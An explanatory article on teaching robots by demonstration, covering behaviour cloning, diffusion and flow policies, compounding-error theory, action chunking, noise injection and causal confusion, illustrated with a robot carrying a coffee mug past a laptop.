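# The limits of teaching robots by demonstration, and what richer supervision adds

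## What does a robot learn from recorded observations and actions?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, means programming a robot by showing it a task instead of writing instructions for it. A person does the task, most often by steering the robot, while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and motor commands. A neural network then learns to produce the recorded commands from the recorded readings. Engineers have used the idea since the late 1980s, first for steering vehicles, and most robots that learn to handle objects today start from it. It is appealing because nobody has to work out the physics of a shirt or a jar lid. But the recordings usually don't include what the person was trying to achieve, why, or how well it went.

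Suppose a full mug of coffee and an open laptop are on a desk. A person steers a robot arm to pick up the mug, keep it upright, carry it around the laptop and set it down on a tray. Other people do the same, making a few dozen recordings in all, and in every one the mug happens to start to the left of the laptop.

### Making the recordings

The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person works a set of controls connected directly to the robot. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built a two-armed rig of this kind, ALOHA, for under $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. Fifty times a second, the computer records an observation, which consists of images from four cameras and the followers' joint positions, and an action, which is the leaders'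 joint positions. When a follower presses on something, it stops short of its leader's position, and the motor controller turns the gap into force. Recording only the followers' positions would therefore lose how hard the person pushed.

Teleoperation requires both a robot and a person for every minute of data. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the operator often feels nothing of the object and that only a fraction of the recordings turns out to be useful. Hand-held grippers let people collect demonstrations without a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one with a small sports camera mounted on a pair of 3D-printed fingers with a trigger. Software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors, and records that path as the action. The robot later carries the same fingers and camera, so its view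 closely matches the one in the recordings. On a task of setting a cup on a saucer, a person collected demonstrations this way more than three times as fast as by teleoperation. On a throwing task, fifteen minutes of teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations. Newer designs such as *RUMI* (2026) add augmented reality and touch feedback for the person holding the gripper.

A policy is the learned rule that takes an observation and returns an action. A rollout is an attempt at the task in which the policy drives the robot by itself, so its own actions determine what the cameras show next. The horizon is the number of time steps in the task. If clearing the mug takes ten seconds at fifty steps a second, the horizon is 500. An observation never captures the full state of the world. A camera beside the desk shows a mug, but not how firmly the fingers hold it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues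 (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape and still leave its mass, friction and contact uncertain.

### Copying as prediction

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning on these pairs. It looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $a_i$ is the action recorded with it, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability (for continuous movements, the probability density) that the policy assigns to that action given that observation. The logarithm heavily penalizes the policy for treating something the person did as nearly impossible. The expression has no term for coffee, laptops or success. The average covers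 only situations in the file, but a rollout can drift into situations outside it.

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the classic early case, a road-following system at Carnegie Mellon University in which a small network steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel road image and a coarse laser range image, passed them through 29 intermediate units and chose among 45 steering directions. Its 1,200 training images came from a road simulator, so it was not yet copying a human driver. The van followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

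A few years later, a human driver replaced the simulator. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* presents a version of the network that learned from a driver's steering for about five minutes and then drove at up to 20 miles an hour. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings lacked views from near the edge and the steering that brings the van back. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each image sideways to make fourteen extra copies and adjusted the steering for each.

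### Two right answers

The first ALVINN also had trouble at forks in the road. The network could produce two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering command often swung back and forth between them.

Handling objects is full of forks. Suppose that half the people pass in front of the laptop and half behind it. Write the first as −1 and the second as +1, so that 0 drives the mug into the screen. A simple policy outputs one number and trains on squared error, which is what the objective above reduces to when the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its output. For an output $x$ the average loss is

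$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 1$$

This equals 1 at the collision and 2 at either correct answer. Adding more recordings in the same proportions does not move the minimum.

In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), Chi, Xu and colleagues trained the network to predict noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded movement, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy movement and the observation. To generate a movement, the procedure starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time. Flow matching, a closely related method, draws a straight line from a random number $z$ to a recorded action $a$ and trains the network to predict the velocity, $a - z$, from a point on the line. Following the predicted velocities from a random start leads to an action. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026),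 robot researchers have increasingly adopted generative policies, which include both methods, to handle the variety in human demonstrations.

These methods still use squared error, so they still average, but they do so separately at each point along the way. At the start, a random number gives no information about which side it belongs to, so the average destination is 0. Halfway along, a point at +0.5 is far more likely to have come from a +1 recording than from a −1 recording, so its average destination is already about 0.76. That average gets closer to +1 as the point moves on. Positive starts end up at +1 and negative starts at −1, and each outcome occurs half of the time.

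The 2023 experiments seemed to support this theory. In Push-T, where a round tip pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the diffusion policy went left or right about equally often across rollouts but kept to one side within each one. It beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks.

Later work, however, found that diffusion policies can lose most of the variety in their demonstrations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies on Push-T data in which every demonstration appeared together with its mirror image. All ten strongly favoured one side, which varied between training runs, and on average 97.6% of a policy's rollouts took that side. A denoiser that the researchers computed exactly from the same kind of recordings split about evenly, so the problem lies in the trained network rather than the theory. Robot actions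 lie close together, so their noisy versions overlap, and the network learns to respond too weakly to the small differences that should separate them. Pairing each recorded action with a nearby sample of noise, instead of a random one, made the rarer solution 6 to 14.6 times as frequent in three simulated tasks, while success on the favoured side stayed almost the same.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, doubt that two-sidedness explains the success of these policies at all. Over 28 benchmarks, squared-error policies did about as well as flow policies on most tasks when both used the same network architecture. Flow policies did better mainly on tasks that required high precision. Replacing a flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success on Push-T only from 0.97 to 0.95, though averaging should have caused far more failures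 if the samples lay on both sides of an obstacle. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow policies to computing the action in several steps, each with its own training signal, with noise added during training.

The arithmetic behind the collision is correct, but collisions seem to be rarer in practice than the toy case suggests, perhaps because two people seldom face exactly the same observation. A policy that always passes in front of the laptop also avoids a collision, but it has lost the other route, even though half of the robot's teachers used it. That becomes a problem when somebody puts a lamp in front of the laptop.

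### Vision-language-action models

Today's large models add knowledge from the internet to the same training method. Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026) dates the change to July 2023 and Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Over 17 months, workers had teleoperated 13 robots to perform kitchen tasks more than 130,000 times. Google used the recordings to train a model that could already interpret images and text. RT-2 received a camera image and an instruction and returned a string of numbers giving the gripper's next position, angle and opening, then repeated this with a new image. It could move a can of cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in the robot data.

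π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, shows how such a model looks now. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe it, a backbone of 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) takes in the instruction, the robot's joint positions and up to four camera views with a few seconds of history. A separate "action expert" of 860 million parameters reads the backbone's internal activity and generates motor commands by flow matching. The training objective is still the average of $\log \pi$. The single observation has become a short history plus an instruction, and the single action has become an action chunk.

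An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once and the robot carries out before the next prediction. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from psychology for ALOHA. With chunks of $k$ steps, the policy predicts only once every $k$ steps, so an error has fewer chances to feed into the next one. Chunks also help when people tend to pause before gripping the mug. The images before and during the pause look the same, so a policy that predicts one step at a time can learn to stand still indefinitely, whereas a chunk can contain both the pause and the end of it. However, chunks make the robot slower to react, because it is acting on an old image while it carries one out. Chi and colleagues found 8 steps best for most tasks in their diffusion experiments. π0.7 predicts 50 steps and executes 15 or 25 of them, which on most of its robots is a third to half a second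 of movement.

### What the recordings hold and what they lack

Copying works best for skills that people can show but not specify. To open a small condiment cup, ALOHA tips it over with one gripper, nudges it into the other and pries up the lid. Zhao and colleagues argue that simulating the contacts and the bending plastic well enough to plan this would take serious research, while a policy only has to react to where the cup and the lid are. With 50 demonstrations, about ten minutes' worth, the robot succeeded 80–90% of the time on tasks such as this and slotting in a battery. ALVINN had the same advantage earlier. After half an hour of training, it followed roads about as well as a system that had taken Pomerleau's colleagues many months to program. Few people could write down how fast a full cup of coffee can safely accelerate, but recordings of them carrying the mug contain how gently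 they lift it and how they slow down before a turn.

A recorded demonstration lacks part of what formally defines a task. Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, define a task by its possible states, the available actions, the way actions change the state, a reward function that scores the results, and a discount on later rewards. A recording contains the actions, what followed them, and partial observations of the states. It has no reward function, so the goal is absent. The person moving the mug may have wanted a clear desk, wanted the coffee away from the electronics, or been fetching the mug for someone, and the motions would be identical. The recording also contains no test for whether the task is finished. Gao and colleagues make this point about washing a cup, where going through the motions correctly does not establish that the cup is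 clean.

The recordings also leave out the reasons for people's actions. People kept the mug upright because it was full and went around the laptop because spilled coffee could ruin it. An empty mug could be carried on its side, and a closed book in the laptop's place would need no detour, but a policy has no basis in the recordings for treating those cases differently. The recordings don't show whether the person was reaching for the mug or for the spot left of the laptop.

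Each recording also shows only one way of doing the job, not which other ways would have worked, such as the other side of the laptop or a grip on the handle instead of the rim. The objective gives every pair the same weight, even if the person in that recording spilled coffee. For π0.7, people therefore scored attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained a mistake. Ai and colleagues write that without this kind of information, a model trained on mixed data "averages together different modes in the dataset".

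Demonstrations don't show a robot how to recover from a mishap unless somebody records the recovery on purpose. When Chi and colleagues taught a robot to wash dishes with data from their hand-held grippers, the demonstrator included cases in which more ketchup landed on the plate and the washing had to start again. The robot learned to resume washing, and it completed the seven-step task in 14 of 20 attempts. In the mug recordings the coffee never slips, so the data include no examples of a mug sliding through the fingers or of what to do about it.

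## Why do small copying errors grow into failures?

Suppose the trained policy carries the mug a centimetre closer to the laptop than anyone did in the recordings. The cameras now show a view slightly outside the training data, so the next action is likely to be slightly worse, which leads to an even less familiar view. A few dozen steps later, the mug may be somewhere no person ever took it. The robot's own mistakes have produced distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Small copying errors grow as each one leads to less familiar situations, and this growth is called compounding error.

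Most supervised learning doesn't have this problem. A program that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph, so the mistake doesn't make later ones more likely.

### Counting lost steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The argument is short. Let $T$ be the horizon, and suppose that on the states the expert visits, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still on the expert's states and $\varepsilon$ still applies. After the first error there is no guarantee of anything, so assume the worst and count every remaining step as lost. An error at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ steps, which gives

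$$\text{expected lost steps} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is about 5 lost steps. If errors did not spread, it would be $\varepsilon T = 0.1$. The average of 5 is a bit misleading because, if errors occur independently, about 90% of rollouts contain no error and the other 10% lose about half their steps each. The mug task has a horizon of 500, five times as long, so its bound is about 125 steps, 25 times as large.

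Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as $T^2\varepsilon$, which is looser by a factor of two, and point out that mistakes can in fact grow quadratically. In one of their examples, from Kääriäinen, a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. It sees the correct previous item during training, but its own previous output in use. For the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$, its expected number of mistakes is 4.7, so the worst case is not only a result of loose counting.

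The assumption that one slip ruins everything is pessimistic, since a person who fumbles a mug can catch it again. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for tasks that allow recovery. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the policy's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 3$, the example above loses at most 0.3 steps instead of 5.

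But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits, including those it reaches by mistake. The policy must have learned how to save the mug from those states; it isn't enough that a person could. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted road images were an early attempt to supply such states artificially. Another approach is to have the expert label the states that the robot reaches by itself.

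### When the horizon drops out

For some tasks the quadratic bound is much too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that training with log-loss, which is the behaviour-cloning objective with its sign reversed, can remove the dependence on the horizon entirely (recounted in Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*).

A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose the learner chooses among 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and each policy always acts the same way in the same state. Log-loss then gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that contradicts even one recorded action. A candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $\delta$ of rollouts matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\delta)^n$. With 50 demonstrations, there is at least a 95% chance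 that every candidate matching all of them departs from the expert in no more than 18% of rollouts.

That calculation does not depend on the horizon. A longer task gives the policy more chances to go wrong, but longer demonstrations also make a bad policy easier to detect, and the two effects cancel.

The result holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the expert's and doesn't grow with the horizon, as it would if the learner fitted a separate policy for every time step. The total score for the task must also have a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a cleared desk and 0 for anything else. If the score counts steps instead, the possible loss grows with the length of the task and a factor of $T$ comes back. Real robots often can't reproduce everything the expert does, and *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) covers this case.

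A more basic condition, that the learner can get actions exactly right, also fails for robots. It is reasonable for discrete actions such as chess moves or words, but not for continuous ones such as joint angles. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that estimates a reasonably gentle curve from $n$ exact points on it. Its typical error can fall to about $1/n$, but its probability of hitting the exact value at a new point is still zero. Under the quadratic bound, the policy therefore errs at every step, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound allows it to lose the whole task. Rounding the actions into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can then compound.

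### Two systems with the same recordings

When actions are continuous, the size of an error matters more than the number of errors. A gripper that is a tenth of a millimetre off has hardly failed, and many physical systems damp small disturbances without correction, as when a marble nudged in a bowl settles back to the bottom. Control theorists call a system stable in this sense if the effect of a disturbance stays within a fixed multiple of its initial size, and that limit shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

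Simchowitz and colleagues prove that stability is not enough. They construct a family of tasks in which the system is stable when left alone and stable when the expert steers it, and in which the expert is smooth and deterministic. A learner can copy the expert's actions on the expert's states with a small error $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. Yet for every way of training a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a task in the family on which the error in use is at least about

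$$1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may react to changes in the state. Adding the same random noise everywhere does not help the policy. Nor does the choice of training method, as long as the robot cannot practise. The theorem covers behaviour cloning, but also methods that infer a reward function from the demonstrations, and even methods that receive the true one.

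If we ignore constants and the ceiling, an error of 0.001 takes 142 steps to reach 1 at this rate, which is less than three seconds at fifty steps a second. Making the initial error ten times smaller delays this by only 47 steps.

The proof uses two systems, A and B, whose demonstrations look identical. Each system has a forward direction and a sideways direction, but the demonstrations contain only forward and backward motion. The two experts act identically during this motion. They would act differently if the system drifted sideways, but it doesn't drift under their control.

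Without any control action, both systems settle down. In A, this happens because forward and sideways motion affect each other in a way that damps both. The expert's forward action happens to cancel part of this effect, and the imitator must copy that action to match the demonstrations. A sideways deviation in A is then multiplied by 1.25 at each step, so it grows. In B, it is multiplied by −0.94, so it switches sides and shrinks slightly.

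The imitator now needs a sideways correction. Near the centre, any smooth policy is approximately linear, so its correction is some number $a$ times the deviation. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.25 + a$ in A and $-0.94 + a$ in B. Expert A removes the deviation in one step with $a = -1.25$, and expert B does so with $a = +0.94$. But either expert's correction, used in the other system, makes the deviation more than double in size at every step. Even the best compromise, $a = -0.16$, makes it grow by about 9% a step in both systems. Every value of $a$ therefore makes the deviation grow in at least one system, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in.

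Other demonstrations in the same task start in a region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The imitator can only approximate that curve, and the resulting error gives it its first small push to the side.

The trick would not work if the learner knew the physics, because it could then discard any policy that makes the system unstable. The trick also depends on the policy being simple. A policy that alternates between the two experts' corrections makes at most one bad move and wipes out the deviation on the next. A policy with memory could watch how the system responds and work out which of the two systems it is in. Policies that choose their correction at random, with the amount of randomness depending on the state, also do better, although another theorem shows that for a broad class of these, errors still grow on rare rollouts instead of typical ones.

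### Unstable systems and better data

None of those tricks works in general when the system is unstable by itself, like a broom balanced on a palm. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow like $2^T$ over $T$ steps for any learner and any policy, including abrupt, random and history-dependent ones, even though the expert keeps the system under control. At that rate, an error of 0.001 reaches about 1 in ten steps. The theorem requires the system to have enough dimensions for the number of steps, since in one dimension a policy can still succeed by trying corrections in turn.

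The problem in both proofs is missing data. Expert A never drifts sideways, so the data contain no examples of it correcting a drift. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's own states are spread out enough in every direction, with a smooth probability density, instead of lying along a thin line. The learner then sees what the expert does slightly to either side and gets the slope of the correction right, as well as its value at the centre. The loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. This holds when the policies are smooth and the expert returns to its course after a disturbance, even if the system itself is unstable.

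Skilled demonstrations tend to produce narrow data. People who clear the desk probably vary a lot in where they grasp the mug and how high they lift it, but they all keep it upright. Their recordings therefore vary widely in position but hardly at all in tilt, and tilting the mug is the mistake that spills the coffee.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested common methods in simulation on a slightly milder version of their hard stable system. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations, ran it for up to 32 steps, and measured how far the state strayed in a direction where the expert stays at exactly zero. With plain cloning using squared error, errors compounded badly. A diffusion policy that produced one action at a time did better, and executing its actions in chunks of 4 or 8 reduced the error further, with no exponential growth. As the cloned policy trained, its error on held-out demonstrations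 fell while its error in rollouts rose.

Random actions caused larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not build up because the system is stable. By the end, random actions performed better than all of the learned policies. So the growing errors came from the feedback loop between the system and a slightly wrong policy that keeps reacting to its own mistakes.

The expert in this simulation had exactly one correct action for every state, so the diffusion policy's advantage can't have come from representing two routes around an obstacle. This supports Pan and colleagues' doubts about the usual explanation for why such policies do well. But the simulation is a single artificial system built to be hard for plain cloning, so it doesn't show how much diffusion helps on tasks that weren't designed that way.

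### Reacting less often

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices in robot engineering can limit the growth of copying errors. The simpler one is action chunking.

Carrying out a whole chunk of actions before looking again can limit errors if the system damps disturbances by itself. During the chunk, the deviation shrinks without interference from a faulty policy, so it is smaller by the next prediction. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe how sensitive the policy and the system are, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

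The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback from the policy. It also assumes that the predicted chunk of actions is consistent, meaning that the policy would stabilize some imagined version of the system, which need not be accurate. This second assumption is hard to check in a neural network. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict several actions but did not enforce it.

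The first experiment used an artificial system of the hard stable kind, with 100 demonstrations of 64 steps. Policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions all reached a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still compounded exponentially when the policy acted one step at a time, but chunking suppressed the growth. The second experiment used a harder simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The demonstrator was itself a trained policy, run without randomness, and the learner received the full state instead of camera images. Any benefit from chunking in this task therefore could not come from handling varied demonstrators or from making up for missing information, such as the pauses in the ALOHA recordings.

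Success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks of actions. It improved much less when the robot predicted a long sequence but executed only the first action. The gain faded for very long chunks, as expected, since executing 32 actions at 20 per second leaves the arm relying on an old observation for about a second and a half.

Whether a robot meets the stability condition depends largely on what its actions mean. If an action is a desired gripper position, a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards that position and corrects small deviations. If an action is a raw motor force, there is no such correction. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller. The hand-held grippers from the previous section record gripper paths, so they belong to the more stable case, where actions are positions.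 But the low-level controller corrects only the arm's position, not the mug's. If the mug starts to slide through the fingers, the arm can follow its commanded path perfectly and still drop it.

Making fewer predictions doesn't explain the benefit of chunking very well, though Zhao and colleagues argue that it gives errors fewer chances to spread. In the mug task, chunks of 25 steps turn 500 decisions into 20. If the chance of error per decision stayed at 0.001, the quadratic bound would drop from 25% of the task to about 1%. But a 25-step prediction has more room for error. If it is 25 times as likely to go wrong, the bound is 26%, which removes the advantage. The benefit must then come from something else, such as the system's own damping or easier prediction.

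### Disturbing the expert

For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. While the expert performs the task, the computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions before the robot executes them. The recording keeps the action the expert intended, without the disturbance. The data then include the expert's responses to situations slightly off course.

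Random noise can find the situations that matter, even though a robot can be slightly off course in many ways, because the noise enters the system through the actions, as the policy's mistakes do. The noise therefore pushes the robot far in the directions where mistakes grow quickly, and those directions receive the most training examples. Directions that barely respond to noise receive few examples, but few are needed because mistakes there grow little.

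The error in use grows at most in proportion to the horizon, instead of exponentially, if three conditions hold. The expert must be able to return to its course after a disturbance. The system, the expert and the learned policy must all be smooth. The noise must also be small enough for that degree of smoothness. Collisions and slipping contacts are often abrupt, so a task such as prying open a lid may not meet the smoothness condition.

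Half of the demonstrations in this scheme stay free of noise. To see why, suppose an expert always brings the robot straight to a target and holds it there. If every demonstration had noise, the robot would almost never be exactly on the target, especially if the actions have many dimensions. A policy could then copy the expert perfectly in every recording and still do something wrong at the target, a mistake that a single clean demonstration would reveal.

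In 300-step tests with HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, noise injection clearly outperformed plain cloning. On HalfCheetah, it matched methods that collect expert data in five rounds and retrain the policy after each, although it collected all its data at once. On the humanoid, it was more reliable than those methods. Larger disturbances worked better, up to a point. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at the higher noise levels, because the policy learned to copy the disturbances.

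The two remedies, adding noise to demonstrations and predicting actions in chunks, don't always combine well. With 50 demonstrations of the tool-hanging task, adding a little noise to half of them also helped. But over a long chunk, the expert reacts to disturbances that occur after the policy has made its prediction, so those reactions are effectively random scatter in the training data.

The experts in all of these experiments were computer programs. Unlike these programs, a person teleoperating an arm with a full mug might react to the disturbances by slowing down, gripping harder or giving up, and some of the disturbances would spill coffee. Zhang and colleagues note that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. For the mug, it might be more practical to disturb its position freely, tilt it only a little, and fill it with water instead of coffee.

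### Why real robots often succeed anyway

ALOHA's demonstrations lasted around 12 seconds each, or 600 steps. An initial error that grew by 5% per step would become several trillion times larger over that time, yet the robot usually succeeded.

This is consistent with the theorems, which show that there are tasks on which simple policies must fail, but not how common those tasks are. Opening a condiment cup may not be one of them. It may also help that ALOHA executes position commands in chunks, and that its human operators are less consistent than the idealized expert in the theorems, so their recordings include some accidental drift and correction. It is hard to know how much each factor contributes without testing them separately on the real robot.

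The success rates give a rough idea of how forgiving the task is. If a fatal error were equally likely at every step, ALOHA's success rate of 80–90% over 600 steps would mean two to four fatal errors per 10,000 steps. The policy outputs continuous numbers and is slightly wrong at practically every step, so nearly all of its errors must fade or make no difference.

The theorems rule out a general guarantee based on copying accuracy. A policy can match held-out demonstrations almost perfectly and still fail when it drives the robot, and the simulated system shows that further training can move copying accuracy and rollout performance in opposite directions. Engineers therefore have to count successes in rollouts. When a policy fails, the theorems suggest checking whether the robot's low-level controller damps errors and whether the recordings show corrections in the directions where the robot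 drifts.

Short tasks can hide how errors compound. If each failure ended the run, a robot that succeeds at 12-second jobs 90% of the time would complete 50 in a row, or ten minutes of work, only about 0.5% of the time. To do much better, it would need a far lower error rate or the ability to notice and recover from mistakes, such as by picking up a mug that has tipped over.

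## Why can a robot learn the right action from the wrong cue?

In the recordings, the mug always starts to the left of the laptop, so a policy that finds the laptop and reaches to its left matches them just as well as a policy that finds the mug. The two policies behave differently only when somebody puts the mug on the right. Researchers use the term causal confusion for learning to act on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. It can arise without any copying errors, so a policy with this problem can still score almost perfectly on held-out recordings.

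### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy learns from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the first policy brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only after braking, so the car never starts to brake. The second policy has to use what is visible through the windscreen, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well.

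The light predicts braking well because braking lasts for many frames. In nearly every frame in which the driver brakes, she was already braking a moment earlier. Once the policy drives, the light reflects the policy's own previous action and no longer carries information about her judgement.

De Haan and colleagues built cases similar to the car thought experiment in simulation. In two control tasks and three Atari games, they added the previous action to the policy's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies trained with or without the previous action predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in the game.

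They also cite a less artificial case from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V. Adding the car's past positions to the policies' input reduced the prediction error on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policies drove, interventions rose from 1.3 to 2.9 on average, and collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues treat every input feature as either a cause of the expert's action or a distraction. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ ways to sort them, which is about a billion for 30 features. Training a separate policy for each would be impractical, so they train one network, masking a random selection of features each time and giving it the mask as an input. The trained network can act under any mask. They then try out masks in the task itself, record the total reward for each attempt, and fit a linear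 model of how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. As the search continues, they try more of the masks that the model predicts will earn more reward.

On the two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. A competing method that also practises in the simulator needed about 1,500 attempts on one of those tasks. A variant asks the expert for the right action in situations where the masked policies disagree most. It worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

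De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings. They planted the misleading cue themselves. The first version of the method also needs a reward for each attempt, which demonstrations do not contain, and a real robot would have to try out bad masks with real coffee. Both versions need input features that separate causes from distractions. Results got worse when the researchers scrambled the three input numbers of one control task so that each mixed both. Camera images arrive as pixels, so another network first has to turn them into usable features, and this step reduced performance somewhat in the games.

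### Repeating the last action

A policy that sees a few past images can infer the previous action even if it isn't printed on the screen, because two consecutive frames usually show how the robot just moved. The policy can then learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. In a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the driver switches from brake to throttle. Over 500 steps, it is right 99.8% of the time, but on the road it would stay stopped after the light turned green.

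Wen and colleagues looked for this in six simulated control tasks, giving each policy two consecutive observations of joint positions. They measured how well a small network could predict the next action from the nine before it. On every task, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with prediction errors about 3 to 38 times smaller. A walker fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some runners never started to move.

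Past observations were still useful because they reveal speed, and the policies did better with them on five of the six tasks. Removing all information about the previous action would therefore remove useful information too. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action, and trained the policy to prevent this. Because the second network already receives the current action, the policy has no incentive to discard what the two actions have in common. In Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, this made the error on held-out actions about ten times larger but more than doubled the reward. With an added limit on how much information the features could carry, the reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The gains with camera images were not significant.

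In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) designed a two-part network for images. The first part takes the history and learns to predict only the change from the previous action to the current one. Repeating the last action means predicting zero change, which doesn't help this part at the moments when the driver reacts. The second part combines features from the first with the current image to choose the action.

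Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in stopped cars in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, and call it the inertia problem. In their simulated recordings, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame, so a policy that receives the car's speed can learn that zero speed means no throttle. The car then stops at a red light and has trouble starting again. The pauses in the ALOHA recordings can make a robot arm get stuck in the same way.

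Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of attempts that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data, because the extra hours added more waiting but little variety. They then trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as a clear road ahead. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, success rose from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a policy that explicitly learns when to stop and go. This policy almost eliminated timeouts, though a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights.

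### Policies with memory today

Many robot policies avoid the copycat problem because they don't use past observations or actions. According to *MemoryVLA++* (2026), most vision-language-action models (VLAs) still rely mainly on the current observation. A policy that sees only the current observation can't copy its previous action, but it also can't tell which drawers it has already searched.

In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that recent diffusion policies given a long history often miss real links between past and future actions, which is the opposite of copying too much. They trained policies to predict past actions along with future ones, and reported a threefold improvement in performance over ten tasks. But *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) describes long-history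 policies trained this way that did not always succeed.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, studied why histories still cause problems. In one simulated task, the policy entered a seven-digit password by pressing buttons, so it had to track how many it had pressed. The researchers tested whether a classifier could recover that number from the policy's internal features. It could on expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts its error was 7.2 times as large for policies trained to predict 10 actions at once, and 2.9 times as large for those trained to predict 50. Predicting 50 actions but executing only 10 also worked much better than predicting 10. The benefit therefore came largely from what the network learned by predicting further ahead, perhaps because repeating the last action is a poor guess for the fiftieth step.

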